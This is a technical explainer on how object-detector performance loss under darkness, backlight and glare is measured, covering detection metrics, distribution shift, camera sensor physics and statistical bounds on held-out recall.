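# Object Detectors under Changing Light and Glare: How Performance Loss Is Measured

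## Detectors, their scores and distribution shift

An object detector is a computer model that takes an image and returns a list of boxes around the objects in it. Each box has a class label ("car", "person") and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Current detectors are mostly neural networks trained on images in which people have already drawn the boxes. Cars, drones and security cameras use detectors outdoors, in lighting conditions that may be rare in the training images, such as an unlit road or a low sun behind a pedestrian. Measuring how much worse a detector does in such conditions requires a few definitions.

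### From boxes to counts

A detector counts as having found a car if its box overlaps enough with the box an annotator drew around the car. The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area both boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Identical boxes have an IoU of 1, and boxes that do not touch have an IoU of 0. If two boxes of equal size are 100 pixels wide and one is 20 pixels to the right of the other, they share 80 of the 120 columns of pixels they cover, so their IoU is 0.67. A shift of a third of the width lowers the IoU to 0.5, the most common limit for a match, so a box can be visibly off its object and still count as correct. At a limit of 0.95, the same box can be off by at most two pixels.

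A box whose overlap with an object of its own class reaches the limit is a true positive. A box without such an object is a false positive (false alarm), and an object without a matching box is a false negative (miss). Detection has no count of true negatives because the places where the detector correctly drew no box can't be counted.

A detector's score also depends on how the evaluation code matches boxes to objects. The code that Piotr Dollar and Tsung-Yi Lin (2015) wrote for COCO, a large collection of labelled photographs on which most detectors are scored, sorts the boxes by confidence and matches each in turn to the unmatched object it overlaps most. An ordinary object can be matched only once, so if a detector draws two good boxes on one car, the one with the lower confidence counts as a false positive. *Benchmarking pig detection and tracking under diverse and challenging conditions*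 (2025) instead uses the Hungarian algorithm, which chooses the pairing for all boxes and objects together. In a crowded scene the two procedures can produce different matches, so a day score and a night score are comparable only if the same code produced both.

From the counts come the two basic measures:

precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives)

recall = true positives / (true positives + misses)

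Precision is the share of a detector's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of the objects that it finds. Both depend on which boxes are counted. A detector typically returns many boxes with low scores, and a system that acts on the output has to discard some of them, using a cutoff score called the operating threshold. Lowering the threshold never reduces recall and may raise it, but usually reduces precision.

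### Five boxes and four cars

An invented street scene contains four cars, A to D, and the detector returns five boxes. The table lists the boxes in order of confidence, using an IoU limit of 0.5, and gives the precision and recall with the confidence threshold set just below each box's score.

| Box | Score | Best overlap | Result | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | car A, IoU 0.82 | true positive | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
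| 2 | 0.90 | car B, IoU 0.72 | true positive | 2/2 = 1.00 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.75 | car A, IoU 0.66 | false positive (A already has a box) | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.60 | car C, IoU 0.57 | true positive | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.30 | none (a reflection) | false positive | 3/5 = 0.60 | 3/4 = 0.75 |

Car D has no box, so it is missed at every threshold. At an operating threshold of 0.5, the system keeps boxes 1 to 4, and its precision and recall are both 0.75. At 0.8, it keeps two boxes, both correct, and misses half the cars.

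Plotting precision against recall for every possible threshold gives the precision-recall curve. Recall never falls as one goes down the table, while precision moves both ways, which makes the raw curve jagged. Evaluators smooth it: at each level of recall they take the highest precision that the detector reaches at that recall or a greater one. Here the smoothed curve stands at 1.00 up to a recall of 0.50, at 0.75 from there to 0.75, and at zero beyond, since no threshold brings back car D. The area under it is 0.50 × 1.00 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.69. That area is the average precision, or AP. (The COCO code samples the curve at 101 levels of recall instead of taking the exact area, which changes the third decimal here.)

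So far the IoU limit has been 0.5. COCO's main score is the average AP over ten limits, from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. At 0.60, box 4 stops matching car C, and AP falls to 0.50. At 0.75, only box 1 still matches, and AP is 0.25. From 0.85 upwards, no box matches, so AP is 0. The average over all ten limits is 0.34, compared with 0.69 for the same five boxes when only the 0.50 limit is used.

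When there are several classes, mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of the AP values for each class. The terms are used inconsistently, however. COCO calls its class-averaged score AP, while *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) uses "mean average precision" for the average over IoU limits. Papers that use only the 0.5 limit, as the older PASCAL VOC benchmark does, often write mAP@0.5. Comparing scores across these conventions can be misleading. *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues, 2019) reports that one detector design, Faster R-CNN, scores 80.5 on PASCAL VOC and 36.3 on COCO. Part of this difference comes from the metric, although the images also differ.

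When lighting conditions are scored separately, their mAPs may average over different classes, because the COCO evaluation code leaves out any class that has no objects in the image set. For example, if the day set contains bicycles and the night set does not, only the day mAP includes the bicycle class.

### What average precision leaves out

AP depends only on the order of the scores, not their size. Halving all five scores in the example leaves AP at 0.69, but a system with a threshold of 0.5 then reports no cars, because the highest score has dropped to 0.475. Darkness that lowered every score evenly would have the same effect.

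This insensitivity to absolute scores is sometimes useful. *Does Your VFM Speak Plant?* (2026) studied general-purpose vision models that search an image for whatever a text prompt names, and found that the same object could score 0.78 under one prompt and 0.15 under another. The study compared prompts by mAP because any common score threshold would have penalized prompts that produced low scores, even when they ranked the boxes well.

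As *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (2025) points out, however, a system in use needs a fixed threshold, and a good mAP does not provide one. In *A Comparative Study of Modern Object Detectors for Robust Apple Detection* (2026), the detector with the best COCO-style score found 1,465 apples and missed 46 at a threshold of 0.05, but it also raised 920 false alarms. Its recall of 0.97 and precision of 0.61 might be acceptable for estimating yield, but would be unacceptable in a car that brakes for every detection. A threshold also cannot simply be copied from a similar model. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) found that the right value for pedestrian detectors varied greatly even between training runs of the same design.

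A threshold chosen in one light may not work in another. In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) set a threshold for YOLOv8x, an already trained detector, so that it would miss at most 20% of objects on clear days. Their images came from BDD100K, a collection of driving videos recorded at many times of day and in many kinds of weather. At the same threshold, the detector missed 28% to 36% of objects at night. Choosing a separate threshold for each night condition could bring the miss rate back to 20%, but the detector then produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image, too many for driving. Its mAP would not have shown that it exceeded the 20% limit at night, or how many false alarms would result from restoring that limit.

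### Which images the score comes from

A detector can do well on the images it was trained on and badly on new ones, so developers divide their labelled images into three sets. They use the training set to fit the network's weights, and the validation set to decide how long to train, which version to keep and where to put the threshold. They keep the test set out of both steps and use it for the final score. Article 3 of the EU's AI Act, as published by the European Commission, also distinguishes validation data, used for tuning, from testing data, used for an independent evaluation.

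The last two are kept apart because a threshold adapts to chance features of the images it is tuned on, so those images no longer provide an independent test. *TRUE-Colon* (2026), a study of polyp detectors for colonoscopy video, advises against fitting a threshold on the same images used for scoring, because the result comes out too favourable.

In this report, a *held-out set* is a random sample from the same collection as the training images, kept out of training. Its lighting therefore resembles that of the whole collection. If one image in twenty in the collection shows a night scene, about one in twenty held-out images will too, so failure at night has little effect on the average score.

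A *reserved set* contains labelled images from one stated lighting condition, such as unlit roads at night, and serves only for measurement, not for training or tuning. A detector's score on the reserved set measures its performance under that condition, however rare the condition was in the collection, while its score on the held-out set measures performance across the whole collection. One can make a reserved set by picking the night images out of a held-out set, provided there are enough of them.

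In *Data Shift of Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Xu (2025) selected the night images from BDD100K's official validation images and made a night-only validation set and a night-only test set. Michaelis and colleagues, whose benchmark consists of artificially degraded images, used four types of degradation for tuning and fifteen others for the final test, and asked developers not to train on any of the fifteen. This is stricter than separating only the images, and it instead tests how a detector copes with a type of degradation it was not prepared for.

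Whether a dataset counts as validation or test data depends on whether anyone made a decision based on its score, not on its name. For example, Michaelis and colleagues based one of their final tests on the official COCO validation images, which is a common practice.

### Three kinds of shift

Behind all this stands one assumption, that the images in use come from the same source as the images in development. Write *x* for an image and *y* for its correct labels (for a detector, the whole list of boxes and classes). A collection is then a sample from a joint probability distribution *p*(*x*, *y*), which says how often each combination of image and labels occurs. Distribution shift means that development has one such distribution and use has another. One can split the joint distribution in two ways:

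*p*(*x*, *y*) = *p*(*x*) · *p*(*y* | *x*) = *p*(*y*) · *p*(*x* | *y*)

where *p*(*y* | *x*) is the probability of the labels given the image, and *p*(*x* | *y*) the probability of the image given the labels. The textbook kinds of shift differ in which factor changes. Xu takes his definitions of them from Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*.

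**Covariate shift** is a change in *p*(*x*) while *p*(*y* | *x*) stays the same. The mix of images changes, but any given image has the same correct labels as before. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) illustrates it with a model that learns to recognise cats and dogs from photographs and then has to recognise them in cartoons. A simple lighting example is a darker image in which a person can still recognise a pedestrian under a weak street lamp. The image contains enough information to identify the pedestrian, so a detector that fails may have been trained on too few such images.

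Xu's experiment fits this reading. He trained a small detector, YOLOv5s, on 40,000 daytime images and got an mAP@0.5 of 31.8% on night images. Training on 20,000 day and 20,000 night images gave 45.5%. Both versions were tested on the same night images, so the 13.7-point difference comes from the training, not from night scenes being harder. Xu ran each training mix only once, with the same random seed, so the last decimal is not very reliable, but a gap of this size probably does not depend on the seed.

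**Label shift** is a change in *p*(*y*) while *p*(*x* | *y*) stays the same. Amos Storkey calls it prior probability shift in the opening chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), edited by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues. For instance, fewer pedestrians are out at night, which can change a detector's score even if it detects pedestrians equally well. Suppose a detector finds 80% of pedestrians and raises 10 false alarms per 100 images. If 100 daytime images contain 100 pedestrians, it has 80 true positives and a precision of 0.89. If 100 nighttime images contain 20 pedestrians, it has 16 true positives and, with the same 10 false alarms, a precision of 0.62. Recall is 0.80 both times. Precision falls only because there are fewer pedestrians, but someone who compared precision alone would attribute the drop to the dark.

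**Concept shift** is a change in *p*(*y* | *x*), meaning that the same image now has a different correct label or different probabilities for its possible labels. Changing light does not change what an object is, but it can cause concept shift when the image no longer determines the label. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) distinguishes deterministic labelling, in which each input has exactly one correct label, from stochastic labelling, in which the input only makes some labels more probable than others. Most road images are close to the deterministic case, but labelling becomes stochastic when glare washes out an object so completely that its pixels are uniformly white. In images collected on overcast days, a plain white patch at the end of the road is nearly always sky. With a low sun ahead, an identical patch may well hide an oncoming car. The probability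 of "car" given that patch has risen, and a detector that sees only the patch can do no better than guess according to the new probabilities. More training images of the same kind would improve the guess but could not recover the detail lost to glare.

Xu's table defines concept shift with *p*(*x*) fixed. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) also allows *p*(*x*) to change. Low sun must be such a case, since it also makes white patches more frequent. The paper calls concept shift the hardest kind of shift for any learning system, because no system can be robust to arbitrary changes in the relation between inputs and labels.

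Real changes in light rarely involve only one kind of shift. Between noon and midnight, the images darken, the pavements empty and some objects are lost in black or white areas, all at the same time, and a drop in mAP does not show how much each change contributed. A fourth kind, sub-population shift, is often more useful for planning a test. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) includes it in its table, where the data are a mixture of groups and only the groups' weights change. Day, dusk and night are such groups, and a reserved set is a sample from one of them. If recall is measured in each group, the overall recall for any mixture is the average of the group recalls, weighted by each group's share of the objects. mAP cannot be calculated this way because it depends on ranking all the boxes in a set together.

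Judging a detector in changing light therefore involves three questions. How does the light change the image, and does the image still contain enough information about the object to detect it? How much performance does the detector lose, on which measure and at which threshold? And what can we conclude from a score on a given set of images about performance in light that the set does not include?

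## How darkness, backlight and glare change the camera image

Each pixel of a camera sensor collects light for as long as the exposure lasts. The light arrives as photons, which free electrons in the pixel. The camera measures the collected charge, amplifies it and stores it as a number, usually from 0 (black) to 255 (white). Yan, Bryson and Dansereau (2025), in *JOCA*, a study of how to design cameras for object detectors, describe the process with a simple equation:

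*I* = *E* · *G* · *φ*

where *I* is the pixel value, *E* the exposure time, *G* the gain (the amplification) and *φ* the rate at which photons reach the pixel. Their model then adds random noise and sets every value above 255 to 255. A pixel at this ceiling is saturated, and any further increase in brightness leaves its value unchanged.

Difficult light can distort the information in an image or destroy it. Distortion changes the pixel values but still gives different surfaces different values, so software could in principle undo it, and a detector could learn to cope with it. Information is destroyed when, for example, a pedestrian and the wall behind her end up with the same value, or with values that differ by less than the noise. No later step can recover that difference. The table lists the main effects at each step of the light's path through the camera.

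| Step | Darkness | Backlight | Glare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lens and windscreen | Little change | Some light from the background spreads over the dark object (distortion) | Stray light adds haze, streaks and spots (distortion) |
| Sensor | Noise hides faint detail (loss) | The background saturates or the object sinks into noise (loss) | The area around the light source saturates (loss) |
| Exposure control | Long exposure blurs moving objects (mostly loss) | Short exposure darkens the object (loss through noise) | Short exposure darkens the rest of the scene (loss through noise) |
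| Image processing | Noise reduction removes faint texture too (loss) | Compression of bright and dark tones (distortion, some loss) | Flattening of bright areas (distortion, some loss) |
| Network input | Small, dim objects vanish when the image shrinks (loss) | Objects appear as dark shapes (distortion) | Edges are weaker than in clear images (distortion) |

### Darkness and noise

Photons arrive at random. If a pixel collects *N* electrons on average, the count varies from one exposure to the next by about √*N*, which is the photon noise. Measuring the charge adds an error of a few electrons, the read noise *r*, which is present even in complete darkness. Independent errors add as squares, so the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is

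SNR = *N* / √(*N* + *r*²)

If a sensor has a read noise of 5 electrons, a well-lit pixel with 10,000 electrons has an SNR of 10,000 / √10,025, or about 100. Reducing the light by six stops, which halves it six times, leaves 156 electrons and an SNR of 156 / √181, or about 11.6. Almost all the noise is still photon noise, since the SNR would only rise to 12.5 without read noise. Read noise matters more at 24 electrons, where it lowers the SNR from 4.9 to 3.4.

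Liu, Shah and Wandell (2024) estimate that in large parts of a night driving scene, a pixel 1 to 3 micrometres wide collects only a few dozen photons in a 16-millisecond exposure. Their estimate comes from *ISETHDR*, a simulation that follows light from the scene's lamps and sky to the sensor.

The effect of noise on detection depends on its size relative to the difference in brightness between an object and its background. Suppose a coat reflects 10% less light than the wall behind it. At 10,000 electrons, the difference is 1,000 electrons and the noise about 100, so the coat is easy to distinguish. At 156 electrons, the difference is 16 and the noise 13, so one pixel is no longer enough to distinguish the coat from the wall reliably. But a detector combines many pixels, and averaging over 100 of them reduces the noise tenfold. A nearby pedestrian may therefore remain detectable in light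 too dim for detecting a distant one, who covers only a few pixels.

A camera can brighten a dark image by raising the gain, but the brighter image may contain hardly more information. In Yan and colleagues' noise model, gain multiplies signal and noise by the same factor, so the signal-to-noise ratio stays the same. Real sensors benefit a little, because amplifying a faint signal before rounding it to a whole number preserves more of it.

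A longer exposure collects more light but blurs moving objects. A cyclist who crosses the image at 500 pixels per second is smeared across 2.5 pixels in a 5-millisecond exposure and 15 pixels in a 30-millisecond exposure.

Yan and colleagues compared two commercial cameras in simulated driving scenes, training the detector together with a neural network that controlled the exposure. At the normal noise level, the detector reached an mAP of 0.318 with the camera that had small pixels and a higher resolution, and 0.289 with the large-pixel camera. With twenty times the noise, it reached 0.234 with the small pixels and 0.276 with the large ones. The large pixels had almost six times the area, so they collected far more light in the same time. The small-pixel camera's images also had motion blur, because its exposure control lengthened the exposure to reduce the noise. The detector had been trained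 on images from the same camera, so unfamiliarity with noise probably does not fully explain the loss.

### Backlight and automatic exposure

Backlight is light from behind an object, such as a low sun behind a pedestrian, which leaves the side facing the camera dark. The difficulty is that the image has to contain very bright and very dark areas at once. A camera's dynamic range is the ratio between the brightest and the darkest signal it can record in one image, and engineers usually express it in decibels:

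dynamic range in dB = 20 · log₁₀(brightest / darkest)

If a pixel can hold 10,000 electrons and its read noise is 5 electrons, its dynamic range is 2,000 to 1, or 66 dB. The range of natural scenes can exceed 100,000 to 1 (100 dB), according to *Smart Cameras* (2020), a review of computational imaging. Liu and colleagues report that headlamps and streetlights at night can be up to 100,000 times as bright as dark areas close to them. In such a scene, a single exposure from the 66 dB sensor loses detail in either the brightest or the darkest areas.

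Automatic exposure determines which end of the brightness range loses detail. A simple method, which Yan and colleagues used as a baseline, multiplies the brightness of the next frame by 127.5 divided by the average pixel value of the current one, so that the average moves to the middle of the 0–255 scale. Suppose a sky at 8,000 cd/m² (candelas per square metre, a measure of how bright a surface looks) fills half the image. The other half shows a shaded road at 200 cd/m², with a pedestrian at 100 cd/m² taking up a small part of it. The average brightness is about 4,100 cd/m², so the sky gets a pixel value of 249, the road 6 and the pedestrian 3. Without the sky in the frame, the road would get 128 and the pedestrian 64.

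The pedestrian is still half as bright as the road, but only three steps now separate them instead of 64. Later processing can brighten the shadows, but it also magnifies their noise and rounding errors. The pedestrian appears as a silhouette, without details of her face or clothes. Her head and shoulders may stand out sharply against the sky while her legs merge with the road. If the camera exposed for the road instead, the pedestrian would be clear, but the sky and any light-coloured object in front of it would saturate.

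A bright light or sky in the frame can cause a camera's automatic exposure to darken the rest of the image. For *Improving Lens Flare Removal with General-Purpose Pipeline and Multiple Light Sources Recovery*, Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2023) used an iPhone 13 Pro to photograph scenes with and without a strong light source. With the light in the picture, the average exposure time fell from 0.985 to 0.075 milliseconds, a factor of 13, or almost four stops. Unless the phone raised its gain to compensate, everything else in the scene became darker by the same factor. In surveillance images of pedestrians, *Gradient-based Camera Exposure Control for Outdoor Mobile Platforms* (2017) found that a bright sky led ordinary automatic exposure to underexpose the scene.

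### Leaving a tunnel

Exposure control works from frames the camera has already taken, so it corrects a change in light only after the change has spoiled at least one image. Tunnels are a severe test because the light at their entrances and exits can change by up to 120 dB, a factor of a million, according to a figure cited in *Learned Camera Gain and Exposure Control for Improved Visual Feature Detection* (Tomasi, Wagstaff and colleagues, 2021).

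The averaging method described above corrects exposure more slowly at the exit than at the entrance. If the whole frame saturates, its average is 255 whether the scene is three or a thousand times too bright, so the method only halves the brightness of the next frame. Starting from a frame 1,000 times too bright, it needs ten steps to reach the right exposure, which takes two-thirds of a second at 15 frames per second. A car at 60 km/h travels 11 metres in that time. At the entrance the frame is dark and its average very low, so the same method can make a large correction in one step. Commercial cameras use more elaborate methods, but a saturated frame gives them no better measurement of the exposure error.

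Tomasi and colleagues drove through Canadian road tunnels with two cameras on the roof and fed the images to ORB-SLAM2, a program that estimates a vehicle's movement by following points from frame to frame. With the cameras' built-in exposure control, the program lost track in all eight trials, each time because of overexposed frames at a tunnel exit. The exits took about 20 frames, or a little over a second. With a neural network that lowered the gain before the car reached daylight, the program kept track in all eight. An object detector would have received the same overexposed frames, although detecting objects is a different task from following points. They also tried to repair the images after capture, but this could not restore the detail lost to saturation.

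High dynamic range (HDR) cameras avoid part of the problem by combining measurements taken at different sensitivities. Liu and colleagues simulated a sensor with a large and a small light detector in every pixel, the small one 100 times less sensitive. At a tunnel exit, the large one saturates while the small one still records the scene outside. Across all their simulated scenes, however, the HDR sensor left an object detector's score for cars at 0.39 and raised its score for people only from 0.224 to 0.244. Few of the scenes contained the conditions in which the small light detector helps, so the average scores reflect little of its benefit.

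### Four forms of glare

A strong light source also affects parts of the image far from it. Some of its light scatters off dust, scratches and grease, and some bounces between glass surfaces, so it reaches the wrong pixels. Photographers call this flare. The survey *Toward Flare-Free Images* (Kotp and Torki, 2023) distinguishes several types of flare by their appearance. How each type affects a detector depends on whether it lowers contrast, adds a shape or saturates pixels.

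**Veiling glare** is a haze around the light source or over the whole image. It adds roughly the same amount of light to an object and its background, and so reduces the contrast between them. Take an object at 200 cd/m² in front of a background at 300:

contrast without a veil = (300 − 200) / 300 = 0.33

contrast with a veil of 1,500 = (1,800 − 1,700) / 1,800 = 0.056

The difference is still 100 cd/m², but software can only partly recover the original image by subtracting the veil. If the background yields 3,000 electrons per pixel in the clear image and the object yields 2,000, the difference of 1,000 is 18 times the noise, given a read noise of 5 electrons. With the veil, the exposure control shortens the exposure until the background again yields 3,000 electrons. The object now yields 2,833, and the difference of 167 is only three times the noise. Stretching the contrast afterwards amplifies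 the noise along with the object, so a coarse outline remains but fine detail is lost.

**Streaks** are bright lines that radiate from the light source. Scratches, dirt and the blades that form the lens opening can all cause them. Dai, Li and colleagues (2023) explain in *Flare7K++* that grease or wear running in one direction can act like a fine grating. In the dark, even a weak lamp may then produce a streak across the entire image. Unlike an even veil, a streak has its own edges and can visually split an object in two or join it to its neighbour.

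**Ghost reflections** are discs, rings or polygons that appear at a distance from the light source. They arise when light reflects off one glass surface and then off another before it reaches the sensor. An uncoated surface reflects about 4% of the light, according to Kotp and Torki, while Liu and colleagues give less than 1% for modern coatings. Two reflections therefore leave less than one ten-thousandth of the light. But if a headlamp is 100,000 times as bright as the roadside, a ghost with one ten-thousandth of its brightness is still ten times as bright as the roadside. (Most ghosts are out of focus, which spreads the light and makes them fainter.)

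A lens can produce many ghosts, because light can reflect between any two of its surfaces and form one. A lens with *n* surfaces has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 such pairs, so a lens of six separate elements, with 12 surfaces, has 66. *Toward Real Flare Removal* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2023) shows that the ghosts usually lie on a straight line through the light source and the centre of the image. When the camera turns, they move in the opposite direction to the light source, so a ghost may cover a pedestrian in some frames of a video and not in others.

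**Saturated areas** form where the light source and its flare together exceed what the pixels can record. *FlareX* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reproduces this in artificial training images by adding flare to a clean image and clipping the sum at the maximum pixel value. An object still contributes to a pixel's value until the pixel reaches that maximum, after which a lamp, a white van and empty sky all produce the same value.

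### Low sun, headlights, wet roads and dirty glass

On the road, these effects occur together. A low sun ahead produces all four forms of glare and also backlights every object in front of it. A hood or the roof edge can shade the lens only when the sun is outside the picture.

Headlights degrade the camera image more at night than by day, even though they are equally bright, because the surroundings are darker and the exposure is longer. The light that reaches the lens is also inversely proportional to the square of the distance, so an oncoming car sends 16 times as much light into the camera at 25 metres as at 100 metres.

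Liu and colleagues photographed a cyclist in front of headlights at different exposure times and simulated a similar night scene with a motorcyclist. Both riders at first became easier to see as the exposure increased from 5 milliseconds, but at 40 milliseconds, the longest exposure, the headlight flare covered a large part of them. The exposure must be long enough for such riders to stand out from the image noise but short enough to limit the glare, and the best setting depends on how close they are to the headlights.

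A dry road scatters light in all directions, but a film of water acts more like a mirror. It reflects much of a car's headlight beam away from the car, so the road and its markings look darker to the camera. Oncoming headlights and a low sun produce long, bright reflections on the wet surface. These reflections are part of the scene, so a cleaner or better lens would only record them more sharply.

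Dirt on the glass in front of a camera causes glare from light sources that would otherwise be harmless. To produce pairs of images, Jin and colleagues photographed a night scene through freshly cleaned protective glass, then smeared oil and dust on the glass and photographed the scene again. Cleaning removes much of the haze and many of the streaks but, as Qu and colleagues point out, not the ghosts, which come from the lens itself. A detector behind a car windscreen may therefore perform differently in the same evening sun before and after the glass is cleaned.

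### Processing and the network's input

Before a detector receives the image, the camera's processor reduces noise, reconstructs the colours and compresses the range of brightness so that the picture looks natural on a screen. The tone curve it uses for this compression is usually steep in the middle and flat at the bright end. Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with the curve *T*(*x*) = 3*x*² − 2*x*³, where *x* is the brightness on a scale from 0 to 1. If one surface is 10% darker than another, their pixel values are 108 and 128 in the middle of the scale (brightness 0.45 and 0.50), but 248 and 255 at the top (0.90 and 1.00). The tone curve therefore further reduces the already low contrast between a white van and a bright sky behind it.

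A smooth curve is reversible in theory, but the camera rounds the results to whole numbers, which merges nearby brightness levels. Manufacturers also rarely publish their curves. Some developers therefore train detectors on the sensor's unprocessed (RAW) data, which avoids the curve but cannot restore anything the sensor did not record.

Finally, the software shrinks the image to the size the network accepts. This averages neighbouring pixels and so reduces noise, which helps with large objects. But a threefold reduction shrinks a distant pedestrian from 12 pixels tall to 4, and in the dark those few pixels may not differ enough from the background to be detected.

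### Why a uniform change is often milder than saturation

Darkening a whole image can leave most of its information intact. If three neighbouring surfaces have pixel values of 60, 90 and 120, halving the brightness gives 30, 45 and 60. The ratios and the positions of the edges stay the same, and doubling the values restores the original. Developers also commonly vary the brightness of training images at random, so detectors have usually encountered such changes. Quadrupling the original brightness would give 240, 360 and 480, but the camera cannot store values above 255, so it records 240, 255 and 255. The second and third surfaces now have the same value, so the edge between them is lost and rescaling the image cannot restore it.

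Contreras, Monroy and Bacca (2025), in *High Dynamic Range Modulo Imaging for Robust Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, multiplied the brightness of 100 road images by factors from 1.5 to 4 and compared two ways of handling values above the limit. An ordinary camera clips them to the limit, while a modulo sensor, which they simulated, starts again from zero, so that a value of 300 becomes 44. The modulo images have dark patches in the middle of bright areas but retain more detail than the clipped ones. The team ran six sizes of the detector YOLOv10 on both kinds of image without retraining and measured F1, which combines precision and recall into one number (2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)).

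For the largest model, F1 was 62.3 on the original images. At three times the brightness, it fell to 35.4 with clipping and 51.7 with wrapping. The detector apparently performed better with the strange pattern produced by wrapping than with the blank area left by clipping. The gap was much smaller for some other models, and one medium-sized model showed none at this brightness. The exact figures are not very reliable because the test used only 100 images and simulated sensors, but none of the six models had a higher F1 with clipping than with wrapping at this brightness.

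The advantage of uniform changes has limits. If the brightness falls by a factor of 20, pixel values of 60 and 65 both become 3 after rounding. Real darkness also brings photon noise, which a digitally darkened daytime image lacks unless someone adds it. A detector's tolerance of dimming is therefore weak evidence of how well it performs at night.

### From the image to the error

*The SET Perceptual Factors Framework* (Williams, 2025) proposes tracing detection failures to the observing system, the environment and the target. Sunlight, for example, belongs to the environment, but it causes saturation only if it shines into the camera, and the saturation matters only if it covers the vehicle the detector should find. The framework contains no measurements, but it shows why "sunny" is a poor description of a test condition.

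The most direct result is that the detector misses objects. Its network responds to edges, textures and shapes. Noise, veiling glare or a short exposure weakens these patterns and lowers the confidence score. If the score falls below the operating threshold, the object is missed. In saturated areas, the patterns may be lost entirely.

A detector can draw false boxes when light adds a pattern to the image or removes the parts of an object that would have identified it. *Security of the Image Processing Pipeline for Camera-based Sensing in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes a test in which a laser shining into the lens caused a detector to miss a stop sign and label a building as a train. With HDR switched on, the detector found the sign. The test shows that such errors can happen, but it covers only one scene with a laser deliberately aimed at the camera, so it doesn't establish how often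 they occur.

Software can also mistake flare for an object. Dai and colleagues warn that systems with two cameras, which calculate distance from the differences between the two images, may mistake scattered light for a nearby obstacle, and that software for following aircraft may lock on to a bright spot of flare instead of the aircraft. They describe both as known risks but do not measure how often they occur. Direct evidence on detectors is scarce because most research on flare has measured how much it degrades the picture, as *PaniCar* (2025), a study of flashing emergency lights, notes.

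Detectors draw poor boxes when light changes the visible outline of an object. *A closed-loop all-electronic pixel-wise adaptive imaging system for high dynamic range video* (2019) shows photographs of a cardboard sun lit from behind. In a long exposure, the bright parts spread, the gaps between them shrank and a face drawn on the disc disappeared. In a short exposure, the face and the gaps were clear, but the background was dark. A detector that relies on such edges will put its box in the wrong place. If glare hides the left 40% of a car and the detector draws a box around the rest, the IoU is 0.60, which can lower the COCO score without changing the score at an IoU threshold of 0.5. Contreras and colleagues also found worse overlap in their clipped images. At four times the brightness, the largest model's IoU fell from 72.9% to 48.8%, though one medium-sized model's fell only from 70.0%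 to 64.7%.

In video, the confidence score may also become unstable because photon noise differs in every frame, exposure control keeps adjusting, and ghosts move across objects as the car turns. With an operating threshold of 0.5, a pedestrian who scores 0.90 in good light is still detected if her score drops by 0.1. If veiling glare has already lowered her score to about 0.52, small fluctuations make her box appear and disappear from one frame to the next. Software that requires several consecutive detections before it accepts an object may then react late or not at all, even if the detector finds her in half the frames.

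## What precision and recall on held-out images do and do not guarantee

If a detector finds 9,200 of the 10,000 objects in a held-out set at a fixed operating threshold, its measured recall is 0.92. Its true recall is the share it would find of all the objects that will appear in use, which nobody can count. Statistical methods can bound the difference between the two, sometimes very tightly, but only if the held-out objects are a fair sample of those in use.

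### The sampling guarantee

For each object there are two outcomes: the detector finds it or misses it. If the *n* objects are independent draws from the distribution met in use, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result from 1963, gives

|measured recall − true recall| ≤ √(ln(2/*d*) / (2*n*)) with probability at least 1 − *d*

where *d* is the accepted risk of an unusually lucky or unlucky sample. With *n* = 10,000 and *d* = 0.05, ln(40) is 3.69, and the square root of 3.69/20,000 is 0.014. The true recall therefore lies between 0.906 and 0.934, with at least 95% confidence. With 1,000 objects the margin is 0.043, and with 100 it is 0.136. Halving the margin takes four times as many objects.

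The formula does not depend on the detector, so it holds for a large neural network as well as for a simple template matcher, even if nobody understands how the detector works. It also gives a wider margin than necessary. Methods that take the measured recall into account give a margin of about 0.005 in this example.

Reusing the set costs surprisingly little. If a team tests 20 finished detectors on the same 10,000 objects and reports the best, the margin has to hold for all 20 at once. Replacing *d* with *d*/20 achieves that, and the margin grows only from 0.014 to 0.018. (Tuning a detector repeatedly on the set is worse, because each new version then depends on the earlier scores.)

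The same formula applies to precision if *n* is the number of boxes above the threshold and those boxes are independent. It does not apply to mAP, which is not a simple proportion of successes.

Even where the guarantee holds, it applies only to average performance. A recall of 0.92 could mean that every object has a 92% chance of being detected, or that the detector always finds 92% of the objects and never finds the other 8%, perhaps because they all stand in front of a low sun. The measured recall and its margin of error are the same in both cases.

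### The assumptions that changing light breaks

The most important assumption is that the test objects and the objects in use come from the same distribution. In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues describe the usual held-out test as a narrow guarantee because a low error certifies performance only on new samples from the same distribution as the test set. Drawing the held-out images at random from a collection does not make that collection representative of the roads, seasons and hours in which the detector will work.

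A detector can do well on such a sample by relying on cues that disappear in other light. Suppose it has learned to recognise cars partly by the dark shadow underneath them. This cue raises the score on held-out images from the same daytime drives as the training images, but at night the shadow merges with the road. *Understanding and Testing Generalization of Deep Networks on Out-of-Distribution Data* (2021) attributes the failure of ordinary tests to cues of this sort, and separates those that coincide with a label in the training data from those that carry no information about it. In its example of the second kind, a model trained on people with black hair became less confident when tested only on people with grey hair, although hair colour did not distinguish its classes.

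The objects in a test set are also not independent, because objects in the same image share the same sun, exposure and windscreen. Ten thousand objects photographed on three evenings still cover only three evenings' light. Neighbouring video frames make the problem worse, since they often show the same objects.

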